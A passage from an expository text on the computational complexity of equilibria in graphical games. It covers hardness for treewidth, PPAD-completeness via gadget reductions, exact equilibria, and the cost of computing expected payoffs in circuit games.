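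The flawed algorithm doesn't store the actions of neighbours that it has already passed, only the best replies to them. But a player's best reply may also depend on neighbours who are still to come. Lampis and Lu give an example with four players who have two actions each. Players 1 and 4 get the same payoff whatever happens. Players 2 and 3 play matching pennies, and the choices of players 1 and 4 determine which of them wants the coins to match:

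| Players 1 and 4 | Player 2 wants to | Player 3 wants to |
|---|---|---|
| choose the same action | match player 3 | differ from player 2 |
| choose different actions | differ from player 3 | match player 2 |

Players 2 and 3 always want opposite things, so there is no pure equilibrium. Suppose the first bag contains players 1, 2 and 3, and the second contains players 2, 3 and 4. When the algorithm leaves the first bag, it can't yet rule out any choices by players 2 and 3, because it doesn't have player 4's choice. In the second bag, it no longer has player 1's choice, so it again rules nothing out and wrongly reports that there is an equilibrium.

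Lampis and Lu show that the algorithm cannot be repaired unless FPT = W[1], even for games with two actions. They prove that the problem is W[1]-hard when the parameter is the size of the smallest *vertex cover*, a set of players that includes at least one end of every line. In a star, for example, the central player alone is a vertex cover. A network's treewidth is never larger than the size of its smallest vertex cover, so the problem is also W[1]-hard for treewidth.

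The reduction starts from a version of the clique problem in which the points are divided into $k$ groups and the task is to choose one from each group so that all the chosen points are connected to each other. Take four groups of 1,000 points. Ten players with two actions each can encode a point's number in binary, so 40 players can choose one point from each group. Each of the six pairs of groups has a checker, who prefers action 1 if the two chosen points are connected and action 0 if they are not. Each checker has two further players, who play matching pennies if the checker plays 0. Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium, so the game has one exactly when four connected points, one from each group, exist.

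The checkers and the players of matching pennies form a vertex cover of 18 players. With a million points per group, we would need 80 players instead of 40 to choose the points, but the vertex cover would still have 18. Each checker's table has roughly a constant number of entries for each pair of points, so the tables grow only polynomially with the number of points. An algorithm of the kind that Thomas and van Leeuwen claimed would therefore find cliques faster than the conjecture allows.

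This is consistent with the earlier results. Games in graphical normal form can still be solved in polynomial time for every fixed treewidth, but the degree of the polynomial has to keep growing with the treewidth.

### Storing only the minority of the neighbours

The natural method is not the best possible, however. In work published at the European Symposium on Algorithms in 2026, Lampis and Lu reduce its exponent from $(\Delta+1)w$ to

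$$\left\lfloor\tfrac{2\Delta}{3}+1\right\rfloor w\ \text{ for treewidth } w,\qquad \left\lfloor\tfrac{\Delta}{2}+1\right\rfloor p\ \text{ for pathwidth } p,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down.

In the simplest case, the bags form a row and the algorithm goes through them from left to right. If a player has six neighbours, then at each bag that contains this player, the algorithm has already met some of the neighbours and will meet the others later. One of these two groups has at most three members, and the algorithm stores only that group.

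At first, the algorithm stores the actions of the one or two of a player's neighbours that it has already met. When it meets the third, it creates an extra bag containing the player and all six neighbours, and keeps only the combinations in which the player's action is a best response. It can then drop the first three neighbours, unless it needs them for something else, and keep the planned actions of the other three. When it meets those three later, their actions must match the plan. The algorithm therefore never stores more than three neighbours per player, except in the extra bags. It creates these bags for one player at a time, so the extra computation doesn't multiply with the width.

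If the bags form a tree, three branches can meet at one bag, with two of the six neighbours in each branch. The algorithm can leave out one branch, but it still has to store the four neighbours in the other two. This is why the saving is about a third for treewidth, compared with a half for pathwidth.

For $\Delta=6$, two actions and a width of 5, the main factor in the running time changes as follows:

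| Method | Exponent | Combinations at width 5 |
|---|---|---|
| natural method | $7w$ | $2^{35}\approx3.4\times10^{10}$ |
| minority method, treewidth | $5w$ | $2^{25}\approx3.4\times10^{7}$ |
| minority method, pathwidth | $4p$ | $2^{20}\approx1.0\times10^{6}$ |

The saving is a factor of about 1,000 for treewidth and 33,000 for pathwidth. A network's pathwidth can be larger than its treewidth, so the last method isn't always the fastest. With six neighbours it has the smaller exponent only if the pathwidth is less than 1.25 times the treewidth. (For pathwidth, Lampis and Lu also give evidence that the exponent is optimal when $\Delta$ is odd.)

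A third algorithm works on networks whose players can be arranged in a line so that few arrows cross any gap between adjacent players. If at most $q$ arrows cross each gap, the algorithm takes $m^q$ steps, times a polynomial. On the street of cafés, two arrows cross each gap, one in each direction, which gives $2^2=4$ combinations, the same as the number of pairs a list can hold.

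## How hard is it to find a mixed equilibrium?

Every graphical game has a mixed equilibrium, so the task is only to find one. NP-completeness is the wrong measure of difficulty for a search that always has a solution.

### When a solution always exists

A polynomial-time reduction from satisfiability to finding an approximate mixed equilibrium would turn each formula into a game, and any equilibrium of that game into either a setting of the variables that satisfies the formula or the answer that none exists. If no setting satisfies the formula, its game still has an equilibrium. That equilibrium would be a short proof that the formula has no solution, because anyone could repeat the translation, check the equilibrium and read off the answer. NP would then equal co-NP, which most theorists doubt. Computing an equilibrium could still be very hard, but Roughgarden (2017), in *Barbados Lectures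 on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, concludes that it is easier than solving an NP-complete problem, under standard assumptions.

In the 1980s, Megiddo and Papadimitriou defined TFNP, the class of search problems that always have a solution and whose solutions are quick to check. TFNP has no known complete problems, because no algorithm can tell in general whether a problem's description guarantees a solution. Theorists therefore divide the class by the type of argument that guarantees one. For PLS, the argument is that repeatedly moving to a better solution must eventually run out of improvements. For PPAD, which Papadimitriou introduced in the early 1990s, it is that a finite path with a beginning must have an end.

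### The end of a line

In the problem *end of the line*, two circuits $S$ and $P$ describe a network of arrows between all strings of $n$ bits. $S$ outputs a possible successor for each string, and $P$ a possible predecessor. There is an arrow from $x$ to $y$ if $S(x)=y$ and $P(y)=x$. Every string has at most one arrow going out and at most one coming in, so the network consists of separate lines and loops. The string of all zeros has a successor but no predecessor, so it starts a line. The task is to find the end of any line, or the start of any line other than this one. Formally, one looks for a string $x$ such that

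$$P(S(x))\ne x\quad\text{or}\quad S(P(x))\ne x\ne 0^n.$$

Here is an instance with three bits. A string with no successor or predecessor has itself in that column.

| $x$ | $S(x)$ | $P(x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 101 | 000 |
| 001 | 100 | 100 |
| 010 | 111 | 010 |
| 011 | 110 | 101 |
| 100 | 001 | 001 |
| 101 | 011 | 000 |
| 110 | 110 | 011 |
| 111 | 111 | 010 |

The line from 000 goes through 101 and 011 and ends at 110. Another line goes from 010 to 111, while 001 and 100 form a loop. The solutions are 110, 010 and 111.

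With three bits, one can follow the line from 000. With 100 bits, the circuits may still be small, but the line can pass through up to $2^{100}$ strings. Any end will do, so there might be a faster way to find one than following the line. Finding a particular end seems to be harder. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) describes work on the specific equilibria that some line-following algorithms reach. Finding those is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

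PPAD is the class of search problems that always have a solution and reduce to End of the Line. A problem is PPAD-complete if it is in PPAD and End of the Line reduces to it.

### Why theorists expect PPAD to be hard

Nobody has proved that PPAD-complete problems need more than polynomial time. Such a proof would also show that P is not equal to NP, since a polynomial-time algorithm for NP-complete problems would solve every problem in PPAD too. But as far as anyone knows, PPAD-complete problems could be solvable in polynomial time even if NP-complete problems are not. PPAD-completeness is therefore weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-completeness.

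Some of the evidence comes from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Finding an approximate fixed point of a continuous function is PPAD-complete. In 1989, Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis proved that any algorithm that treats the function as a black box, only evaluating it at points of its choice, needs exponentially many steps in the worst case. Daskalakis and colleagues note that all known algorithms work this way. An algorithm that reads the function's code could conceivably do better.

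Cryptographers have found another kind of evidence by constructing instances of end of the line that are hard if certain codes are secure. *SNARGs for Bounded Depth Computations from Sub-Exponential LWE* (Kalai and Zhang, 2020) relies on two assumptions. The first is that *learning with errors*, the problem of recovering secret numbers from linear equations that contain small random errors, is hard even for algorithms that run in sub-exponential time. The second is that counting the solutions of formulas with very few variables is hard on average, which requires counting to take nearly exponential time.

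There is now reason to doubt the assumption about counting. *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage* (2026) explains that the algorithms OpenAI and Anthropic used to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 also count solutions in sub-exponential time if the clauses have a fixed length. But PPAD's hardness doesn't depend on that assumption. Jawale, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *SNARGs for Bounded Depth Computations and PPAD Hardness from Sub-Exponential LWE*, derive it from the assumption about learning with errors alone. Kalai, Lombardi and Vaikuntanathan (2022), in *SNARGs and PPAD Hardness from the Decisional Diffie-Hellman Assumption*, instead use an assumption about powers in cyclic groups that many encryption systems also rely on. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) cites a 2026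 proof of PPAD-hardness from yet another standard cryptographic problem.

### From a line to a coloured cube

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding an approximate mixed equilibrium is PPAD-complete. Nash had used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that equilibria exist, and their proof works in the opposite direction, turning a fixed-point problem into a game. Graphical games are central to the proof, although the best-known version of the result is about three-player games whose payoffs are listed in a single table.

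They begin by turning end of the line into a fixed-point problem. Take a cube with sides of length 1, and cut it into a huge number of small cubes. Each small cube has one of four colours, which determines how the function moves its centre:

| Colour | Displacement |
|---|---|
| 0 | $(-\alpha,-\alpha,-\alpha)$ |
| 1 | $(\alpha,0,0)$ |
| 2 | $(0,\alpha,0)$ |
| 3 | $(0,0,\alpha)$ |

Here $\alpha$ is much smaller than the side of a small cube. Between the centres, the function blends the nearby displacements. These must cancel out at a fixed point, which is only possible if all four colours are present. Colour 0 is needed to offset the positive movements of the other three, and each of those is needed to offset colour 0's negative movement in one coordinate. Fixed points can therefore lie only near a corner where small cubes of all four colours meet.

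Most of the cube's interior has colour 0. A thin path runs through it and follows the arrows of the end-of-the-line network. Each string has its own place near the edges of the cube, and whenever there is an arrow from $x$ to $y$, the path continues from $x$'s place to $y$'s. Three dimensions give these segments enough room to pass one another without getting too close. A layer of colours 1, 2 and 3 surrounds the path, so colour 0 can meet all three only where the path starts or stops. The start at $0^n$ is an exception, because there the layer merges with the colours on the faces of the cube.

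For the three-bit instance above, the four colours would meet in three places, which correspond to 110, 010 and 111. The loop between 001 and 100 has no ends, so it adds no meeting place.

The cube has exponentially many small cubes, but a circuit of polynomial size can compute the colour of any one of them without listing them all. It applies $S$ and $P$ to a few strings and checks whether the path passes by that small cube.

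### A gadget that copies a probability

The remaining task is to build a game that evaluates this circuit. A player with two actions, 0 and 1, can represent a number between 0 and 1 by the probability of playing 1, so three players can represent a point in the cube. *A Direct Reduction from k-Player to 2-Player Approximate Nash Equilibrium* (2010) credits Goldberg and Papadimitriou with the idea of *gadgets*, small games whose equilibria perform arithmetic on these numbers.

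The simplest gadget copies a number. It has an input player, an output player and a go-between, W. The output player gets 1 for choosing a different action from W:

| | W plays 0 | W plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| output plays 0 | 0 | 1 |
| output plays 1 | 1 | 0 |

W is effectively betting on which of the other two will play 1. By playing 0, W bets on the input player, and by playing 1, on the output player:

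| | input 0, output 0 | input 0, output 1 | input 1, output 0 | input 1, output 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W plays 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| W plays 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Let $p$ be the probability that the input player plays 1, and $q$ the probability that the output player does. W's expected payoff is $p$ from playing 0 and $q$ from playing 1. If $q>p$, W always plays 1, so the output player always plays 0 and $q=0$, contradicting $q>p$. If $q<p$, W always plays 0, so the output player always plays 1 and $q=1$, contradicting $q<p$. Therefore $q=p$ in every equilibrium.

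For example, if the input player plays 1 with probability 0.3, so does the output player. W is then indifferent between the two bets and chooses each with probability 1/2, which makes the output player indifferent too. At any other probability, W or the output player would want to change.

The argument also works for well-supported approximate equilibria. If $q$ were larger than $p+\varepsilon$, playing 0 would be worse for W by more than $\varepsilon$, so W would still have to play 1 for certain. The copy is therefore accurate to within $\varepsilon$.

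Other gadgets differ only in what W gets for playing 0. For playing 1, W always gets 1 if the output player plays 1, and 0 otherwise. With inputs $p_1$ and $p_2$, the results are as follows:

| Operation | W's payoff for playing 0 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| constant $c$ | $c$ | $\min(1,c)$ |
| multiply by a constant $c$ | $c$ if the input player plays 1, otherwise 0 | $\min(1,c\,p_1)$ |
| add | the number of input players who play 1 | $\min(1,p_1+p_2)$ |
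| subtract | 1 if the first plays 1, minus 1 if the second does | $\max(0,p_1-p_2)$ |
| multiply | 1 if both input players play 1, otherwise 0 | $p_1p_2$ |

Multiplication works because players randomise independently, so the probability that both input players play 1 is the product of their probabilities. Squaring a number $p$ therefore requires a second player who also plays 1 with probability $p$. If the same player served as both inputs, W's expected payoff would be $p$ instead of $p^2$.

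The gadgets place no restrictions on the input players' payoffs, so the output of one gadget can be the input of another. *A Direct Reduction from k-Player to 2-Player Approximate Nash Equilibrium* notes that all the gadgets work at once in equilibrium as long as no player is the output of more than one gadget. The gadgets can even form a loop, in which case the players' probabilities must solve an equation. If several gadgets use the same number as input, copying gadgets can duplicate it, which keeps every player's neighbourhood small.

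### Closing the loop

The circuit that computes the colours takes bits as input, but the coordinates are probabilities. To extract the bits, the game needs a comparator, a player who gets a payoff of 1 for playing 0 if player A plays 1, and a payoff of 1 for playing 1 if player B plays 1. The comparator plays 1 if B's probability is higher and 0 if A's is higher. For the coordinate 0.7, comparison with ½ gives the first bit, 1. Subtracting ½ leaves 0.2, which is less than ¼, so the second bit is 0, and more than ⅛, so the third bit is 1. The bits 101 mean that 0.7 lies between ⅝ and ¾.

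If the two probabilities are equal, the comparator is indifferent and may play 1 with any probability. No gadget can avoid this. Suppose a comparator always played 0 in a tie. Let B always play 1, and let A copy the comparator. If A's probability is 1, there is a tie, so the comparator plays 0 and A's probability should be 0. If A's probability is less than 1, the comparator plays 1 and A's probability should be 1. This game would have no equilibrium, which contradicts Nash's theorem.

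A point on the boundary between two small cubes can therefore produce "bits" such as 0.4, which make the rest of the calculation meaningless and might create equilibria that don't correspond to any fixed point. To prevent this, Daskalakis and colleagues repeat the calculation at $41^3=68{,}921$ points in a tiny grid around the original point and average the displacements. The grid is so small that at most one of its 41 layers in each direction can be too close to a boundary, so at most $3\times41^2=5{,}043$ points, or about 7%, are unreliable. If one of the four colours were missing from the reliable points, the unreliable ones would be too few to bring the average displacement to zero.

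Finally, the game adds the average displacement to the three coordinates and makes the coordinate players copy the result. These players can be in equilibrium only if the average displacement is almost zero, which means that all four colours meet nearby. Anyone who finds an equilibrium can therefore read off the coordinates, locate that place in the cube, and use it to find the end of a line.

The resulting game has two actions per player and at most three neighbours. It follows that finding an approximate mixed equilibrium is PPAD-hard even for such games. In this proof, however, the tolerance is exponentially small, because the cube has to hold exponentially many small cubes along each side. Chen, Deng and Teng (2006), in *Computing Nash Equilibria*, use a cube with many dimensions instead, which can have exponentially many cells of moderate size. A tolerance that shrinks only polynomially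 with the size of the game is then small enough. *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria of Action-Graph Games* (2008) states the corresponding result for graphical games with at most three neighbours and payoffs of 0, 1 and 2. (Constant tolerances needed further ideas.)

### From many players to three, and then two

Goldberg and Papadimitriou showed how to turn a graphical game with thousands of players into a standard normal form game with only a few. They first colour the players so that no two share a colour if they are neighbours or affect the same third player. If nobody has more than $d$ neighbours, about $d^2$ colours are enough. Each colour then gets one representative, who picks a player of that colour and an action for that player. If the other representatives pick all of this player's neighbours, the representative gets the payoff the player would have received.

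Representatives would otherwise pick only the players with the highest expected payoffs. To prevent this, the construction pairs them up and has each pair play a version of matching pennies. The players of each colour are numbered, and if both representatives pick the same number, one of them, the pursuer, wins a large amount and the other, the evader, loses it. Being predictable would put either at a disadvantage, so both pick all the numbers with almost equal probability. The matching pennies payoff doesn't depend on the actions they choose for those players, so the original payoffs alone determine those actions. If a representative picks a certain player 1% of the time, and chooses action 1 for them 0.3% of the time overall, that player's mixed strategy is to play action 1 with probability 0.3.

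With three neighbours per player, this method needs ten representatives. For 1,000 players with two actions each, every representative has 200 options, and the table has about $10^{24}$ entries, compared with $10^{304}$ for the original game in standard normal form. The table's size is polynomial in the number of players, but the exponent is ten. In the first version of their paper, in September 2005, Daskalakis and colleagues reduced the number of representatives to four by adding copying gadgets so that fewer colours are enough. Redesigned gadgets for addition and multiplication later reduced this to three.

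They also translate in the opposite direction, from a payoff table for a fixed number of players to a graphical game. They create a graphical player for each action of each original player, and use gadgets to compute the expected payoff of every action and shift probability away from those with lower payoffs. The resulting game again has two actions and at most three neighbours per player, and its size is polynomial in the size of the table.

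Finding a mixed equilibrium is therefore essentially as hard for a game given as one table with a few players as for a game given as many local tables. Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists, however, is easy with one table and NP-complete with local tables. The translation doesn't remove this difference because it preserves only mixed equilibria. The representatives' games of matching pennies ensure that the new game never has a pure equilibrium, even if the original had one.

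A few months after the first proof appeared, Chen and Deng showed that finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete for two players as well. Two-player games had seemed likely to be easier, because they always have an equilibrium with rational probabilities and methods similar to linear programming apply to them. Some of the researchers involved had conjectured that a polynomial-time algorithm exists for the two-player case.

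Daskalakis and colleagues give a short proof of this. With only two representatives, each payoff depends on a single pick by the opponent, so it can reproduce a sum of separate payoffs from each neighbour, as in a polymatrix game, but it can't depend on a combination of two neighbours' actions. The main construction needs no products of two probabilities, and most of its gadgets already have payoffs that are sums of this kind. The rest are easy to change. For example, an OR gate can get ¼ for playing 0 and, for playing 1, ½ for each input that plays 1. It then prefers 0 if neither input plays 1, and prefers 1 if one or both do. Raising the ¼ to ¾ turns it into an AND gate.

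A few more adjustments split the players into two groups with lines only between the groups, so two colours are enough. The proof also shows that the problem is PPAD-complete for polymatrix games with at most three neighbours per player.

### Why the problem is in PPAD

PPAD-completeness also requires a reduction to end of the line, which expresses the search for an equilibrium as a walk along a line. Nash's proof uses a rule that shifts probability towards profitable actions and leaves a mixed strategy profile unchanged only if it is an equilibrium. One can divide the space of mixed strategy profiles into tiny cells and label each corner with the action, among those with positive probability there, whose probability the rule reduces most.

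An algorithm by van der Laan and Talman starts where everyone plays their first action and moves from cell to cell according to the labels. Each cell has at most one next and one previous cell, so the cells form lines. A line can end only at a cell whose corners have labels for all the actions of some player. The rule can't increase any of this player's probabilities by more than a tiny amount anywhere in that cell, and since the probabilities add up to 1, it can't reduce any of them by much either. The labels show the largest reduction for any player, so no other player's probabilities fall by much, and therefore none rises by much. If the cells are small enough, all profiles in that cell are approximate equilibria.

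Turning this into circuits for $S$ and $P$ requires computing the labels quickly, and the labels depend on the players' expected payoffs. A local table already lists every combination of the neighbours' actions, so adding up the payoffs, weighted by their probabilities, takes polynomial time. Some more concise formats make this step much harder. If the number of neighbours has a fixed limit, one can also translate the graphical game into a three-player game and apply the result for big tables.

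This walk produces an ordinary approximate equilibrium, in which players may still use poor actions with small probability, but the gadgets require a well-supported one. Daskalakis and colleagues show how to convert the first into the second in polynomial time by removing each player's poor actions and rescaling the other probabilities. The tolerance increases from $\varepsilon$ to roughly a constant times $\sqrt\varepsilon$. With three players and payoffs of at most 1, for example, a tolerance of 0.0001 becomes about 0.09. Starting with a smaller $\varepsilon$ offsets this increase, so both versions of the problem are PPAD-complete.

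### Exact equilibria

All these results are about approximate equilibria. With three or more players, an exact equilibrium may require irrational probabilities, as in Nash's poker game, and the gadgets can easily be used to build other examples. Suppose a player V plays 1 with probability $x$. A copying gadget and a multiplication gadget produce another player who plays 1 with probability $x^2$. Let V be the output of a comparator that plays 1 if $x^2$ is less than ½ and 0 if it is more. If $x^2$ were less than ½, V would play 1 for certain, so $x^2$ would be 1. If $x^2$ were more than ½, V would play 0 for certain, so $x^2$ would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so $x^2$ must equal ½, and $x=1/\sqrt2$, which is irrational.

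The same method works for any polynomial that is negative at 0 and positive at 1. Daskalakis and colleagues construct a graphical game in which one player's equilibrium probabilities are exactly the polynomial's roots between 0 and 1. They point out that Bubelis had already proved a similar result in the 1970s.

One could still ask for the first hundred digits of an exact equilibrium, but an approximate equilibrium may not provide them. If a lone player chooses between payoffs of 0.50 and 0.51, always taking 0.50 is an approximate equilibrium with a tolerance of 0.01, but the only exact equilibrium is always taking 0.51. The exact equilibrium is obvious here, but in larger games a wide range of profiles can fall within a small tolerance, with no quick way to tell which are close to an exact equilibrium.

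In 2007, Etessami and Yannakakis introduced the class FIXP, which contains the problems that reduce to finding a fixed point of a function computed with addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maximum and minimum. They proved that finding an exact equilibrium of a game with three or more players is complete for this class. They also showed that getting close to an exact equilibrium is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given number, a problem that no one had shown to be in NP.

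If the function may multiply only by constants, its fixed points can be rational, and the class shrinks to PPAD. Two-player and polymatrix games fall into this case because their payoffs involve no products of several opponents' probabilities. They therefore always have a rational equilibrium, and finding an exact one is still in PPAD.

### Equilibria with a required property

Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but not that one exists with a particular property, so finding an equilibrium with that property can again be NP-hard.

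Finding an equilibrium becomes hard if players must receive a minimum payoff. We can turn any formula into a game with one player for each variable and one for each clause. A variable player chooses true or false and gets the same payoff either way. A clause player has only one action and gets 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. Each local table is small, and every profile is an equilibrium because nobody can gain by deviating, so finding one is trivial. But an equilibrium in which every clause player expects a payoff of 1 exists only if some setting of the variables satisfies the formula. Even if the variable players randomise, every outcome that can occur in such an equilibrium must make all the clauses true.

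Greco and Scarcello studied such requirements for graphical games, including minimum payoffs for chosen players. Gilboa and Zemel in 1989, and Conitzer and Sandholm in 2003, had already shown that many questions of this kind are NP-hard for two-player games in standard normal form. One example is whether there is an equilibrium with at least a given total payoff. With pure strategies, that question is easy in standard normal form.

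*A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011) proves that deciding whether a graphical game has more than one equilibrium is NP-hard, even with two actions per player and at most five players in each local table. Whenever a game constructed in the proof has several equilibria, at least one is pure, so the problem remains NP-hard even if players may use only a coarse set of probabilities, such as 0 and 1.

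## Why does it matter whether expected payoffs can be computed?

In a mixed equilibrium, no player can raise their expected payoff by switching strategies, so checking or finding one requires knowing expected payoffs. The *expected payoff problem* is to compute a particular player's expected payoff, given a game and a mixed strategy for every player. This is easy with small local tables. Frank has two neighbours in FRIENDS, so his expected payoff is a sum of eight terms. A payoff program, however, outputs the payoff for only one profile at a time. If a player has 100 neighbours who each randomise between two actions, the expected payoff is an average over $2^{100}$ combinations of their actions.

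### An average that counts solutions

Take a star whose leaves are the variables of a formula. Each leaf plays t or f with probability ½, and the player at the centre gets 1 if the formula is true and 0 otherwise. With $n$ leaves, all $2^n$ settings are equally likely, so the central player's expected payoff is

$$\frac{\text{number of settings that satisfy the formula}}{2^n}.$$

For the clauses "$X$ or $Y$" and "not $X$ or $Y$", two of the four settings satisfy both, so the expected payoff is ½. Multiplying the expected payoff by $2^n$ gives the number of satisfying settings. Counting these is #P-complete, so computing the expected payoff is #P-hard for games in general form, even on a star with two actions per player. The payoff program itself is fast, since it evaluates the formula only once.

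Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, and it can be much harder. If every clause in a Boolean formula has at most two variables, finding a satisfying assignment takes polynomial time, but counting the satisfying assignments is #P-complete. Toda proved in 1991 that a polynomial-time algorithm that could get any such count in a single step could solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy.

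The payoff program doesn't have to contain a formula. Suppose a player gets 1 if the people at the film have a total weight above some threshold, and everyone else tosses a fair coin. The expected payoff is then the fraction of all possible groups that exceed the threshold, and counting those groups is also #P-complete if the weights can have many digits. (With small whole-number weights, one can keep a list of the possible totals and their probabilities.)

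### Checking an equilibrium by counting

Schoenebeck and Vadhan use the same idea to show that checking a mixed equilibrium can be a counting problem. Given a circuit with $n$ inputs, they create a player for each input and one more player, the judge. The judge gets ½ for playing 0. For playing 1, the judge gets the circuit's output on the other players' actions. The input players play matching pennies in pairs.

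Suppose the judge plays 1 and everyone else tosses a fair coin. The input players can't gain by deviating, and the judge gains by switching to 0 exactly when fewer than half of all inputs make the circuit true. Checking whether this profile is an equilibrium therefore determines whether at least half of the inputs satisfy the circuit. If the number of satisfying inputs is one short of half, the judge loses only $2^{-n}$ by playing 1, so the tolerance has to be smaller than that.

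Finding an equilibrium of such a game also shows, through the judge's strategy, whether at least half of the inputs work. Players of matching pennies have to mix evenly in every equilibrium, so the judge's best reply always depends on how many inputs work. Schoenebeck and Vadhan lower the payoff for playing 0 slightly, to $\tfrac12-2^{-(n+1)}$, to avoid a tie when exactly half of them do.

The proof still works on a simple network. If we give each input player a separate partner for matching pennies, the network is a tree with the judge at the centre. But when we ask about pure equilibria in the star, the leaves are indifferent, so we can choose a single setting for them and don't need to compute the average payoff.

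When payoffs are given as local tables, the mixed problem is probably easier than the pure one, since it is PPAD-complete rather than NP-complete. When payoffs are given by programs, each player has two actions, and the tolerance can be exponentially small, the mixed problem is probably harder, because it is at least as hard as counting while the pure problem is still NP-complete.

### Estimating payoffs by sampling

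A rough estimate of an expected payoff is much easier to get. One can draw a random profile from the players' mixed strategies, run the payoff program on it, repeat this $N$ times and take the average. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that this average is off by $t$ or more:

$$\Pr\big(|\text{average}-\text{expected payoff}|\ge t\big)\le 2e^{-2Nt^2}.$$

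For an error below 0.01 with 99% certainty, we need $N\ge\ln(200)/0.0002$, or 26,492 samples. The number of players doesn't appear in the formula, so the same number of samples is enough for a star with 100 leaves or a million.

To check a whole profile, we have to estimate the payoff from every action of every player. With 101 players and two actions each, that makes 202 estimates. If we divide the 1% risk equally among them, 53,033 sampled profiles are enough, and all the estimates can use the same samples.

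High precision, however, is impractical with sampling, because halving the error takes four times as many samples. To tell a count of $2^{99}$ from $2^{99}-1$, the error has to be below $2^{-101}$. That would take about $10^{61}$ samples, far more than the total number of settings, $2^{100}\approx10^{30}$. Sampling also doesn't help decide whether a formula has a solution, because if only one setting out of $2^{100}$ satisfies it, the samples will almost certainly miss it.

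### Circuit games and graph games

Schoenebeck and Vadhan classify checking and finding according to how precise the equilibrium has to be. In the table below, a "fine" tolerance may be exponentially small, and a "coarse" one is constant or polynomially small. (For two players, "fine" means exact.)

| Game | Checking, fine | Checking, coarse | Finding, fine | Finding, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
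| Local tables | P | P | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |
| Circuits, two actions per player | $\mathrm{P}^{\#\mathrm P}$-complete | BPP-complete | $\mathrm{P}^{\#\mathrm P}$-hard | BPP-hard |
| Circuits, two players, exponentially many actions | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete | EXP-hard | $\mathrm{S}_2\mathrm{P}$-hard |
| Circuits, many players, exponentially many actions | co-NP$^{\#\mathrm P}$-complete | co-NP$^{\mathrm{BPP}}$-complete | EXP-hard | $\mathrm{S}_2\mathrm{P}$-hard |

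$\mathrm{P}^{\#\mathrm P}$ contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve if it can obtain counts in one step. BPP contains those that a randomized polynomial-time algorithm can solve with a small chance of error. The entries with PPAD come from later work by other researchers.

In the second row, the columns differ in whether the problem involves counting or sampling. Theorists usually regard problems in BPP as tractable, so checking a coarse equilibrium is easy in practice. Finding one may still be hard, because BPP-hardness is only a lower bound. Schoenebeck and Vadhan's best upper bound comes from guessing an equilibrium and checking it by sampling.

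A player with exponentially many actions may also have too many alternatives to try. Checking whether a profile is an equilibrium is therefore co-NP-complete for two players, even though their expected payoffs are easy to compute from a list of the proposed probabilities. Both difficulties occur in the last row, where showing that a profile isn't an equilibrium requires guessing a better action and then counting to confirm that it is better.

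EXP is the class of problems solvable in exponential time, and some of these problems are provably outside P. Therefore, no polynomial-time algorithm can find exact equilibria of two-player circuit games, whether or not P equals NP. This holds even if the algorithm only has to compute one bit of information about an equilibrium, so the difficulty is not just that an equilibrium can take exponentially long to write down.

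The proof starts from a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, with payoffs between −½ and ½. Such a game has a *value* $v$, the amount that the first player gets in every equilibrium. Deciding whether $v$ is at least 0 was already known to be EXP-complete for circuit games. Schoenebeck and Vadhan let both players pass:

| | Player 2 plays the old game | Player 2 passes |
|---|---|---|
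| Player 1 plays the old game | 1 plus player 1's old payoff | 0 |
| Player 1 passes | 0 | 1 |

These are player 1's payoffs. Player 2 gets their old payoff if both play, 1 if exactly one of them passes, and 0 if both pass. In equilibrium both players mix between playing and passing, so player 1 must be indifferent. If player 2 plays the old game with probability $q$, this means that $q(1+v)=1-q$, so player 2 passes with probability

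$$1-\frac{1}{2+v}.$$

Player 2 passes at least half the time exactly when $v\ge0$, so knowing whether it does is enough to answer the original question.

### When two players are enough

If expected payoffs are easy to compute, finding a mixed equilibrium in a many-player game is no harder than finding one in a two-player game. Daskalakis, Fabrikant and Papadimitriou (2006), in *The Game World Is Flat*, proved this by reducing the first problem to the second. Their reduction applies to succinct games of polynomial type, which have at most polynomially many players and actions, if a *straight-line program* of polynomial length computes each expected payoff from the players' probabilities. Such a program is a fixed sequence of additions, subtractions, multiplications, maximums and minimums in which every intermediate result stays between 0 and 1.

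The reduction resembles the one from payoff tables to graphical games, except that gadgets carry out the program's operations to compute each action's expected payoff. The resulting graphical game then reduces to a two-player game, as any graphical game does.

If an ordinary polynomial-time algorithm can compute expected payoffs, the problem is also in PPAD, because the labels for the walk through tiny cells can then be computed quickly. *Multilinear Games* emphasises that polynomial type is crucial here, because if players had exponentially many actions, even writing down a mixed strategy would take too long.

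Circuit games with two actions per player are of polynomial type, but their expected payoffs are #P-hard to compute. If the tolerance can be exponentially small, finding equilibria in these games is unlikely to reduce to finding equilibria in two-player games. Solutions to PPAD problems can be checked quickly, so such a reduction would give short proofs of the answers to counting questions, and NP would equal co-NP.

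### Formats with easy averages

Most of the concise formats for games have enough structure to make the average easy. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden say that such a format has the *polynomial expectation property*, and go through a long list of examples:

| Format | How to compute an expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Graphical normal form | weight each entry in the player's local table by its probability and add them up |
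| Polymatrix and hypergraphical games | compute an average for each separate game and add them up |
| Congestion games | for each road, compute the probability of every number of users, then average the delays |
| Symmetric games | if all players use the same mixed strategy, compute the probability of every head count |

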